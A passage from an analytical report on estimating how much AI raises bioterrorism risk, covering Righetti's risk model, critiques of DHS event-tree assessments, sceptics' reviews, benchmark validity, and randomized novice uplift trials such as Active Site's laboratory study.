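Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, to enter their own figures. Their median estimates for the yearly probability of an epidemic were 0.1% today and 0.6% if AI crossed both thresholds. (The web page for the report, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives this lower pair as Righetti's own conclusion, but the report itself gives 0.15% and 1.0%.)

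The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning and may have stayed close to his numbers. They also disagreed much more than the medians show. For several inputs, one reviewer's entire range lay above another's.

Righetti considers the differences between his estimates and the reviewers' small compared with the overall uncertainty. That is fair for the level of risk, but the estimates differ more on how much risk AI would add, which is what a release decision depends on. The specialists' median for expected deaths rises from 5,000 to 7,000 a year, while Righetti's rises from 2,000 to 14,000. At about $8.75 million per life, a value Righetti takes from US government guidance, the increase comes to about $18 billion a year using the specialists' medians and $105 billion using his.

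### Homeland Security's model and the attacker who adapts

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried something similar on a much larger scale. A 2004 presidential directive required it to assess biological threats every two years, and it completed the first assessment in January 2006, according to the National Academies. The assessment ranked 28 disease-causing agents by risk, to guide spending on defence.

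A contractor built the risk model around an event tree, a diagram that branches at each event in an attack and has a probability on every branch. Dozens of specialists supplied probabilities for the attackers' choices, such as the target and the agent. Other models then estimated how many people would fall ill.

DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the method. The Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), Parnell, Borio and three other members of the review committee wrote that the detail created an illusion of precision, and that the tool's intended users couldn't see its assumptions or easily try out other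 scenarios and defences.

Their most basic objection was that attackers, unlike machine parts, look for the weakest point in the defences. DHS had asked experts for the probability that terrorists would choose a given agent, much as an engineer might estimate the probability that a reactor part will fail.

An event tree that assigns fixed probabilities to an attacker's choices can overstate how much a defence reduces risk. Suppose an attacker can take one of two routes, with a 10% chance of success by route A and 8% by route B. Experts think there is a 60% chance that the attacker will choose A, so the tree gives an overall chance of success of 9.2% (0.6 × 10% plus 0.4 × 8%). The government then strengthens its defences until route A works only 1% of the time. Still using the 60% estimate, the tree now gives 3.8%, so the risk seems to have fallen by almost three-fifths. But an attacker who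 knows the odds would have chosen A before and will now choose B, so that attacker's chance of success has fallen from 10% to 8%, a drop of only a fifth.

Parnell and colleagues also argue that if DHS had assessed the attacks of 11 September 2001 in this way, it would have multiplied several small probabilities and dismissed the threat. This argument is only partly convincing, because any one plot among thousands is improbable, and an assessor who adds up all the plots may still find a high total. The more serious mistake is to assume that attackers will stick to their plans after the defences change.

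The committee proposed three alternatives, all of which derive an attacker's actions from the attacker's aims. In one, the government chooses its defences, the attacker sees them and picks the best response, and the government then reacts with whatever it has prepared.

DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments. DHS (2008) had also written its own technical review of the committee's draft. DHS had made some changes by its second assessment in 2008, but Parnell and colleagues said none of them would alter the committee's findings.

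Righetti avoids some of these problems. His model has six inputs, which anyone can change in an online version. But it still treats the decision to attack as a probability and gives the attacker only one route. He estimates the risk before safeguards, and these simplifications matter less for that than for estimating how much a safeguard would help. If one company restricted its AI model, for example, an attacker might switch to an open-weight one. Lowering the laboratory success rate in the calculation would then overstate the safeguard's benefit.

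Models of adaptive attackers can err in the other direction, because they assume that attackers understand the defences and choose well. Righetti cites research finding that many lone terrorists are incompetent and make operational mistakes. In the invented example, the true reduction in risk might therefore lie between a fifth and three-fifths.

### Numbers that show where experts disagree

Experts can still disagree about a risk after putting it into numbers. In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used data on past infections among laboratory staff to estimate the chance that research on potential pandemic viruses would accidentally cause a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory did such research, replied in 2015 with a far lower estimate, arguing that records from other laboratories didn't apply to one with his precautions. Lynn Klotz then challenged Fouchier's calculation. Righetti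 cites their exchange as evidence that experts can reach vastly different conclusions even with similar models.

Numerical estimates can show where two people disagree about a risk. Suppose secure laboratories have had one infection for every 500 years of operation, or 0.2% a year. A critic applies that rate to a new laboratory. Its director says three extra precautions would each stop nine infections in ten, and calculates a rate a thousand times lower. Both accept the historical record and the multiplication, but they disagree about whether the precautions work that well and whether they fail independently, since one careless employee might defeat all three. Inspectors could investigate both questions, which verbal ratings such as "low" and "high" would have hidden.

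The main argument for numerical models is that they show where people disagree, even if the final number is wrong. Suppose two officials use Righetti's model and get yearly probabilities that differ by a factor of ten. A trial could bring them closer if they disagree mostly about laboratory success. But if they disagree about how many people want to cause an epidemic, another trial would waste money, and they should ask the intelligence agencies, which may have private evidence. Righetti compared his own inputs with those of his reviewers. The superforecasters' range for science graduates' willingness to attack was about three times as high as his, and both groups of reviewers thought people without science degrees were less likely to overcome practical obstacles than he had assumed.

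A rough number can be enough to justify a cheap safeguard, as with the break-even calculation for if-then rules. Suppose AI crossed both of Righetti's thresholds, and a safeguard would prevent a tenth of the 12,000 additional deaths a year that he estimates. At his value per life, the safeguard would be worth about $10.5 billion a year, or $105 million if his estimate were a hundred times too high. A filter that cost $20 million a year would be worth its cost in either case, but a restriction that cost medical research $2 billion a year would be worth it only if the higher figure were right.

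## The case that neither approach is yet sound enough

Several numbers in Righetti's model are guesses, and some researchers think the threat scenarios and test scores used in such models are little better. They accept that AI could make biological attacks more likely, but they object that companies and governments already act on scenarios nobody has checked and on tests that may measure the wrong thing.

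*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* is the most thorough version of this complaint. Aidan Peppin and 12 colleagues posted it in December 2024 and published a revised version in June 2025. Most worked at universities or at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, but four worked for Cohere or Mistral, AI developers that would have to comply with any new rules. They relied on public studies, so readers can check their reasoning.

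### Two conditions and four studies

Peppin and colleagues set two conditions for saying that an AI system increases biological risk. The threat scenario (they call it a threat model) must be sound and specify the kind of system involved, and there must be a robust way to test it. They applied these conditions to the two scenarios they thought policymakers discussed most: a language model helping someone find information and plan an attack, and a biological tool helping someone design a more harmful agent.

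The comparison for the planning scenario covered four studies. In an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the organisers concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But no group worked with the internet alone, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had added. RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, in the 100-person experiment that Walsh used, did include internet-only groups and found no statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without saying how many people took part. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in every study except the MIT exercise, so the results are less independent than they look.

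Peppin and colleagues concluded that the chatbots of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with internet access, but the studies were too small to support this. If a trial had 50 people in each group and their marks out of ten had a standard deviation of two, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of about 1.1 marks on any one task, and would often miss a smaller one. In Walsh's calculation, an improvement of roughly one mark on each of five tasks tripled the chance of a successful attack. A null result from a trial of this size is therefore compatible with either no added risk or a large increase. This supports the reviewers' criticism of the studies' methods more than their conclusion about the chatbots.

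Their evidence on biological tools has a similar weakness. They point out that structures predicted by AlphaFold work less well in some drug-design calculations than structures measured in a laboratory, and that biological data are expensive and often private, so progress should be irregular. They also cite ratings adapted from a 2018 National Academies report to argue that biological tools do not overcome the barriers of skill and resources. Those ratings predate most of today's tools, so they can't show whether the tools have lowered the barriers.

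The strongest part of the review is its demand for analysis of the whole chain from intention to release. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected information from a chatbot with success at any later step. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials, though Righetti's later estimate was about three times as high. The same gap in evidence exists for biological tools. In *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that nobody knows whether an AI-generated design has practical value until somebody makes and tests it.

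Peppin and colleagues therefore called for biologists and risk managers to help study the whole chain, and for more attention to AI models built for biology than to general-purpose ones. They wanted policymakers to promote precise scenarios and controlled experiments instead of requiring tests that lack validity. They also wrote that dismissing the danger would be irresponsible.

### What has changed since 2024

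The review's description of AI systems is now out of date. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology tests, ten times each, and found dramatic improvements. The evidence also changed quickly between the review's two versions. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues quoted OpenAI's judgement that its o1 models posed limited risk because they could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. By June 2025, they had replaced this with OpenAI's report on a newer system, deep research, which had reached the company's "medium" risk threshold because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. They still concluded overall that harm from AI was a future risk, not an immediate one.

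Peppin and colleagues thought language models were unlikely to present a risk as long as they had no specialised biological abilities and could not interact with later steps in the chain. AI agents can now operate biological tools, and OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks have connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Their conclusion therefore doesn't cover today's leading systems, even if it was right when written. The advice to concentrate on models built for biology is somewhat less convincing for the same reason.

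Peppin and colleagues' demands for better research have held up much better, and later work has met some of them. RAND Europe's index covers biological tools, and researchers have run controlled trials of laboratory skill. Righetti's model covers the whole chain, but it relies mostly on expert judgement where Peppin and colleagues wanted measurements.

They also wanted developers to be more open about their methods. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks the published reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a framework for reporting chemical and biological tests. Outsiders can now check a report against a common list. But these three reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, so the comparison can't show what less forthcoming developers leave out.

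In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) assessed the quality of the tests using item response theory, which estimates task difficulty and model ability together, as SecureBio's index does. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, though a set of harder tasks still separates the models. Recent gains are concentrated in hard tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". A sceptic would say that "theorized" means the link between these tasks and an actual attack is still an assumption.

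### Why programmes with money and scientists failed

The sceptics' historical argument comes mainly from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she studied the American, Soviet and South African weapons programmes and Aum Shinrikyo's. She found that information and expertise did not guarantee success, which also depended on how a programme organised its work, how well its managers ran it, and whether its staff could learn from one another. Secrecy made all of this harder because it restricted who could talk to whom.

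Ouagrham-Gormley's later book, also called *Barriers to bioweapons*, draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet laboratory that recruited leading virologists in the 1970s. The virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from scientists at another weapons facility. American scientists, who had no such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades. She counts only the Soviet Union and the United States as having succeeded, and even their success was limited.

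She attributes much of this to tacit knowledge. An experienced biologist may say that cells look "happy" without being able to explain what that means, and may not know which of their own habits make an experiment work. Living organisms are also unpredictable, and skill with one doesn't transfer well to another, so a group that fails with one agent and switches to a second largely has to start again.

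If she is right, a threat scenario that gives its attackers money and trained scientists, as the Munich exercise did, leaves out much of the difficulty. A better scenario would also explain who manages the work and how the attackers learn from failures they have to hide.

Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a particular weapon, and he said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through every stage, he thought of something else they would need to know at each one, and he conceded that it was not so simple. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding detail can make an event seem more likely, but their forecasters read a finished story. Detail seems more useful when experts have to list what an attacker would need, as the scientist did.

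Somebody has already put a benchmark's questions into words, but a beginner in a laboratory may not notice what has gone wrong and so can't ask about it. SecureBio calls its Virology Capabilities Test a "tacit knowledge benchmark", but by Ouagrham-Gormley's definition, knowledge is no longer fully tacit once a virologist can turn it into a written question with a correct answer. Models' high scores could mean that much supposedly tacit knowledge can be written down, or that the test misses the part that can't.

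In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that assessments relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. As evidence, they cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and conversations with three models from 2024 whose technical guidance they judged accurate. They conclude that those models could already guide a motivated user. The Belfer Center at Harvard likewise says that AI can substitute for knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire.

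Brent and McKelvey tested models from the same year that Peppin and colleagues found no immediate risk, so progress in AI can't explain the disagreement. The two groups accept different evidence. Brent and McKelvey treat accurate written guidance as a sign of danger, while Peppin and colleagues want to know whether people who receive it do better than people who don't. The bomb-maker's case shows that a determined person can master difficult practical work alone, but he wasn't working with living material.

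The historical evidence has limits too. It comes from a few programmes, partly from decades-old memories, and military planners may have wanted more reliable weapons than a terrorist would need. None of those programmes had AI. A lone user with a chatbot doesn't have to manage a secret team, so some organisational barriers might matter less. Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that technology removes the need for expertise, because new tools create problems that require new expertise (summarised in George Mason University, 2024). *Bioweapons proliferation*, a peer-reviewed article that takes tacit knowledge seriously, argues that existing concepts of it are insufficient for assessing the threat or designing specific policies against it.

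### Apathy and exaggeration

Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with US State Department sponsorship, criticise both complacency and hype. They think AI may help people find information, and that violent groups who want biological weapons would benefit most. But they consider skill in handling living organisms a greater barrier than obtaining materials, and they call the anticipated risk from AI hypothetical. They expected no increase in the use of biological weapons over the next few years, a forecast that is hard to test because attacks are rare.

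They also trace how the MIT exercise, which had at most a dozen students and no control group, helped set the policy agenda. The journal Science reported it, and a series of further reports helped bring the subject to senior policymakers. Within months, the British prime minister was warning about AI and biological weapons, and an American executive order included a plan to study the danger.

Exaggerated warnings have a longer history. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, recalls that an American commission predicted in 2008 that an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, most likely a biological one, would occur by 2013. Even if the commission meant only that an attack was more likely than not, this implied a chance of at least 13% a year. One failed prediction doesn't prove that the probability was wrong, but it is a good reason to ask how later predictions were made.

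Lentzos and colleagues worry that focusing on AI will make the disarmament community lose sight of other risks, and of the political and social reasons states and groups choose particular weapons. They propose a structured assessment by individual states, independent experts or a scientific advisory body under the Biological Weapons Convention. They don't specify what such an assessment would measure, so it would face the same methodological problems as the studies Peppin and colleagues reviewed.

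### Two expert reports with different levels of urgency

Expert bodies can disagree about urgency even when they agree on many of the facts. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper on open-weight AI, compares two 2025 reports, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* and RAND's *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models*.

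According to Özcan and colleagues, both reports find that AI can't yet create a biological threat automatically and that users still need substantial expertise. The National Academies focus on biological tools and find important limits, which suggests a need for continued monitoring. RAND focuses on language models and warns that they are rapidly approaching expert performance in biology, which suggests a need for earlier prevention.

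The groups reached different conclusions largely because they examined different things. The National Academies committee's task was to consider biological tools and datasets, with a focus on agents that could cause an epidemic or pandemic, so its relatively calm conclusions don't contradict RAND's warning about language models. But a minister who had read only one of the reports might reasonably choose a different policy than if they had read only the other. Neither report focuses on what happens when a language model operates a biological tool.

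### Whether to act before there is proof

Özcan and colleagues argue that governments should not wait for better evidence. In their view, the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake because nobody can recall an open-weight model. RAND adds in its defence-in-depth report that some safeguards take years to build. If a safeguard takes three years and convincing evidence arrives one year before an attack becomes feasible, a government that waits for the evidence will lack that safeguard for the first two years in which the attack is feasible.

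The sceptics answer that badly founded rules can also do harm. The National Academies warn against restricting biological research unnecessarily. Rules can also target the wrong models. A 2023 American executive order, since rescinded, set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Peppin and colleagues object that developers can easily manipulate such a definition, for instance by changing the share of biological data, and that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones. A company might also conclude that its model is safe because the model passed a required test that measures the wrong skill. Brent and McKelvey also worry about poor tests, though they fear that such tests understate the danger.

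The invented figures here show how much it matters whether a government can withdraw a rule. Suppose a rule costs £100 million a year in lost research, and there is a 30% chance that the threat it addresses is real. A one-year study costing £10 million would establish whether it is. The table gives the average net benefit over five years, depending on how much harm the rule would prevent each year if the threat is real.

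| Policy | Rule prevents £400 million a year | Rule prevents £2 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule and never withdraw it | £100 million | £2,500 million |
| Study first, then adopt the rule if the threat is real | £350 million | £2,270 million |
| Adopt the rule, study, and withdraw it if the threat is not real | £370 million | £2,770 million |

Acting and studying at the same time is best in both columns, but only if the government withdraws a rule that proves useless. If rules tend to stay in force regardless, the sceptics are right to want the study first when the stakes are moderate. If the harm exceeds about £1.2 billion a year, acting immediately is better even if the rule is permanent. Officials therefore need an estimate of the harm before they can choose, and the sceptics doubt that anyone can yet supply a reliable one.

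The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues want developers to demonstrate that an open-weight model is safe before they release it, so weak evidence counts against release. Peppin and colleagues place the burden on those who want restrictions, opening their conclusion with Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

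## Do test scores predict what people can do in a laboratory?

An if-then rule based on a benchmark works only if a model's scores track what people can do with its help. Peppin and colleagues found that the evidence did not establish this link. The rule would trigger costly safeguards unnecessarily if scores rose without people becoming more capable in the laboratory, and would trigger them too late if people became more capable before the scores reflected it. In February 2026, one team reported that language models gave novices no clear benefit in a laboratory, and another reported a large benefit for novices on tasks done at a computer.

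### Three kinds of validity

Validity is how well an indicator measures what assessors use it to judge. The three kinds that matter here are content, ecological and predictive validity, and a driving theory exam can illustrate them.

A written driving exam has content validity if its questions cover what drivers need to know. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers troubleshooting experiments with viruses, but not obtaining supplies or handling living cells. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a paper on SecureBio's agent test of the same name, adds that good answers to questions don't show whether a model can do research that takes several steps and software tools, so the test's developers gave models tasks of that kind. In one check, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which joined pieces of DNA. This covers more of the work than a quiz does, but it isn't evidence of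 a beginner's manual skill, because the robot did the handling.

Ecological validity depends on how closely test conditions resemble real ones. A written driving exam has less of it than a drive along a busy road. Experts usually write benchmark questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts, but a beginner's questions may do neither. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* raises a related concern, that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. In November 2026, the company introduced a test of 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data.

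Models can do much worse when nobody points out what matters. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, gave AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. Agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a beginner wouldn't know which hint to give. The criteria reflect what each laboratory decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice, so 41% could understate the models' judgement.

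A driving exam has predictive validity if people who score well go on to have fewer accidents. Nobody can establish this by reading the questions, because a narrow quiz might predict accidents well if careful people both score well and drive safely, and a realistic exam might predict them badly if most accidents have some other cause, such as drinking. To test a biology benchmark's predictive validity, researchers would have to give people in a laboratory several models with different scores and see whether they do better with the higher-scoring ones. A single trial provides only one data point on the relationship between benchmark scores and laboratory performance.

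### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks of access to a fully equipped laboratory. None had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

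Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The first group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. All participants received four hours of training in using language models before the assignment, then attended up to 39 four-hour sessions.

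The five tasks together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They worked alone and could not ask anyone for help. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

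The trial's preregistered main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models and would presumably welcome a reassuring result, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. But the registered plan and blind scoring left little room for a funder to influence the main outcome, and Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

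### Four successes against five

People with language models succeeded about four-fifths as often as the internet group (5.2% against 6.6%, a risk ratio of 0.79). The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's 6.6% is the true rate without AI, that interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of about 1.6% to 17%. The result is therefore consistent with the models lowering the success rate, making no difference, or more than doubling it. If three more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.38.

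Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Far fewer did, which made the groups hard to compare.

The trial still rules out very large effects. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, a group of 77 would have had about 21 successes, and the chance of four or fewer would have been about one in a million. An approximate 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better. An improvement of ten points, the laboratory threshold in Righetti's model of a lone attacker, therefore looks unlikely for these AI models and tasks over eight weeks.

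Some results suggest a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, though it met that threshold (P = 0.025) among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session. But the researchers made this comparison on four tasks, and chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 10% of the time.

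The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a few capable people can put their group ahead at many steps, which makes this result weaker evidence than it seems. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that is not statistically significant.

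Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and people. It estimates that a novice with AI would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. (The upper limit matches the main result's by coincidence.) For the three core tasks together, the model estimates a ratio of 1.32, even though the AI group did slightly worse on them, because its estimate also draws on the other results. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the outcome, so it deserves less weight than a registered one. A modest benefit is still the most plausible reading of the trial.

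The results count against the view that tacit knowledge is a general barrier. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Some practical skills that are hard to put into words seem fairly easy to show on video.

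The trial left out obstacles that an attacker would face. Participants had a free, stocked laboratory, had no reason to hide, and never had to combine their separate tasks into one project. In these respects, their success rates overstate what a novice could do alone. But the trial may understate how much AI could help a more practised user, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image of their work for a model to examine.

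### Larger gains at a computer

Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, worked with SecureBio on the other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. It involved 57 novices and eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without language models. The other 47, who had a technical background and could program, each typically did one longer coding or design task, either with or without language models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

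The researchers report that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, meaning the odds of a right answer with language models divided by the odds without them. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

On VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with language models, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices' scores rose from 10.4% to 41.3% with language models, compared with 31.0% for experts. Experts outscored novices who used language models on only one of the four tests with an expert baseline.

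Language models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices using language models scored 25.3%, while a model working alone scored 49.2%. The novices failed to get or recognise many of the right answers the models could give. They were also overconfident. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without AI.

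Language models gave no advantage on one long virology task, where the AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. They suspect that this removed much of the benefit, because finding the right source is a large part of how a model helps a novice. The evidence for this explanation is weak, since participants accidentally received incomplete instructions and some models refused to help.

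Only ten people answered most of the written questions, so the study is stronger evidence that the benefit holds across many questions than that it holds across many people. The researchers also could not hide from participants which condition they were in. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a similar effect in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. According to the report, non-experts with language models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet.

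| Study | Success with internet only | Success with language models | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Laboratory trial, typical task (later analysis) | Modelled | Modelled | Risk ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Computer-based biology tasks | About 5% | Just over 17% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Written protocols | Not stated | Not stated | Odds ratio 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) |

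Odds ratios and risk ratios are not directly comparable. If 5% of people could write a feasible protocol without AI, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 20% could do so with it, four times as many. If 50% could do so without AI, the same odds ratio would mean about 82%, only 1.6 times as many. The institute reports the odds ratio without the underlying percentages, so the practical size of the effect is uncertain.

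The institute also reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This seems to conflict with the Active Site trial, but the institute has not published the number of participants, their success rate, or any results for people without a model. Those last results are needed to judge how much the model contributed, because more than half of the internet group in the Active Site trial succeeded at a task that experts had thought hard.

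The link between use and success is also hard to interpret, because motivated people may both ask more questions and work harder at the bench. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link in cell culture and found no clear one, but their interval is wide enough to include a substantial effect.

### How both results can be true

Internet access is a much stronger baseline on some tasks than on others. Virologists tried to keep questions that a web search could easily answer out of VCT, so people restricted to web searches were likely to do badly. In the laboratory, the internet group could watch somebody carry out the technique online. A test can therefore show a large uplift partly because its writers left out questions that the internet would have helped people answer.

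A benchmark also scores each question separately, whereas the laboratory trial's main outcome required success at three tasks. To use invented figures, if a novice had a 40% chance at each task without AI and a 50% chance with it, the chance of completing all three would rise from 6.4% to 12.5%. That is almost double, but in groups of 77 it would mean about five successes without AI and ten with it. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of roughly that size.

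The person using a model's advice matters more in a laboratory than at a computer. A novice at a computer can copy the model's answer without understanding it, but at the bench they have to notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge the reply and then do the work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) reports that models tested on real laboratory protocols were comparatively good at reasoning from experimental evidence and worse at tasks that needed tacit knowledge or an expert's sense of the best approach. A novice probably needs the most help with the latter tasks.

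Participants in the Active Site trial seem to have noticed this. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

Chan and colleagues conclude from the two studies that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The same may be true for professional scientists. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

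However, the trial's result for novices can't be applied to trained biologists, who account for most of the attacks in Righetti's baseline. Hong and colleagues suggest that the same model might help experts more, because they can spot wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions. For now, a high score on a knowledge test is reasonable evidence that a model would help with planning and design, but poor evidence that it would enable a novice to complete the laboratory work.

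### Wrong advice and newer models

In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published a different explanation for the trial's result. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose suitable materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

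The original analysis may have overstated how much a lack of practical skill held people back. It counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, and only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and according to the notebooks, only 29 people used a correct combination and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29).

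Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If the models had led all of them to the right choices and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly were likely to be more capable in other ways. Still, it suggests that bad advice caused a substantial share of the failures, which better models could prevent even if no one's manual skills improved.

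Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. SecureBio has some interest in this explanation because it makes several of the benchmarks whose value the trial put in doubt. A correct answer from a newer model also doesn't prove that a participant would have followed it successfully. But the evidence from the notebooks is specific, and other researchers with access to them could check it.

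The reanalysis also shows that the choice of test matters a great deal. OpenAI's o3 outscored nearly all the virologists on VCT, yet models of its generation often failed to help novices with a design step that involved no physical work. A test of that step using novices' own questions might have predicted the trial's result better. Even a test on a similar subject can mislead. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, people with models from the same period averaged 78% on a DNA-design task, compared with 17% for people without them. That study's participants were programmers with a clearly defined problem, whereas the trial's participants had to identify the problem themselves.

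No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, gave some reasons in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. The trial occupied a team of four for more than a year, and four new leading models came out during it. He considers skilled staff a greater constraint than money. The trial cost $1.9 million. By his figures, VCT cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million.

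Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks still track real ability. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding a second model to a trial is relatively cheap. A trial with an older model, a newer one and a control group would begin to provide the several data points needed to test predictive validity. He also points out that scores in different areas of biology tend to rise together, so a benchmark might be a useful predictor even if its questions don't resemble laboratory work.

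The size of these trials would depend on how large an effect policymakers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, about three times as many as Active Site had. A trial of the original size would almost certainly detect a rise from 5% to 25%. Researchers could also learn more by measuring how far each participant gets instead of counting only those who finish.

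Even a larger trial of novices would leave out some of the more worrying users. Righetti notes that the Active Site trial directly addresses only one threat scenario, in which a beginner attempts laboratory work they could not otherwise do. He wants researchers to start piloting trials with teams of experts, though such teams are harder to recruit, success at new research is harder to define, and the work would need closer oversight.

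### What forecasters expected, and how they reacted

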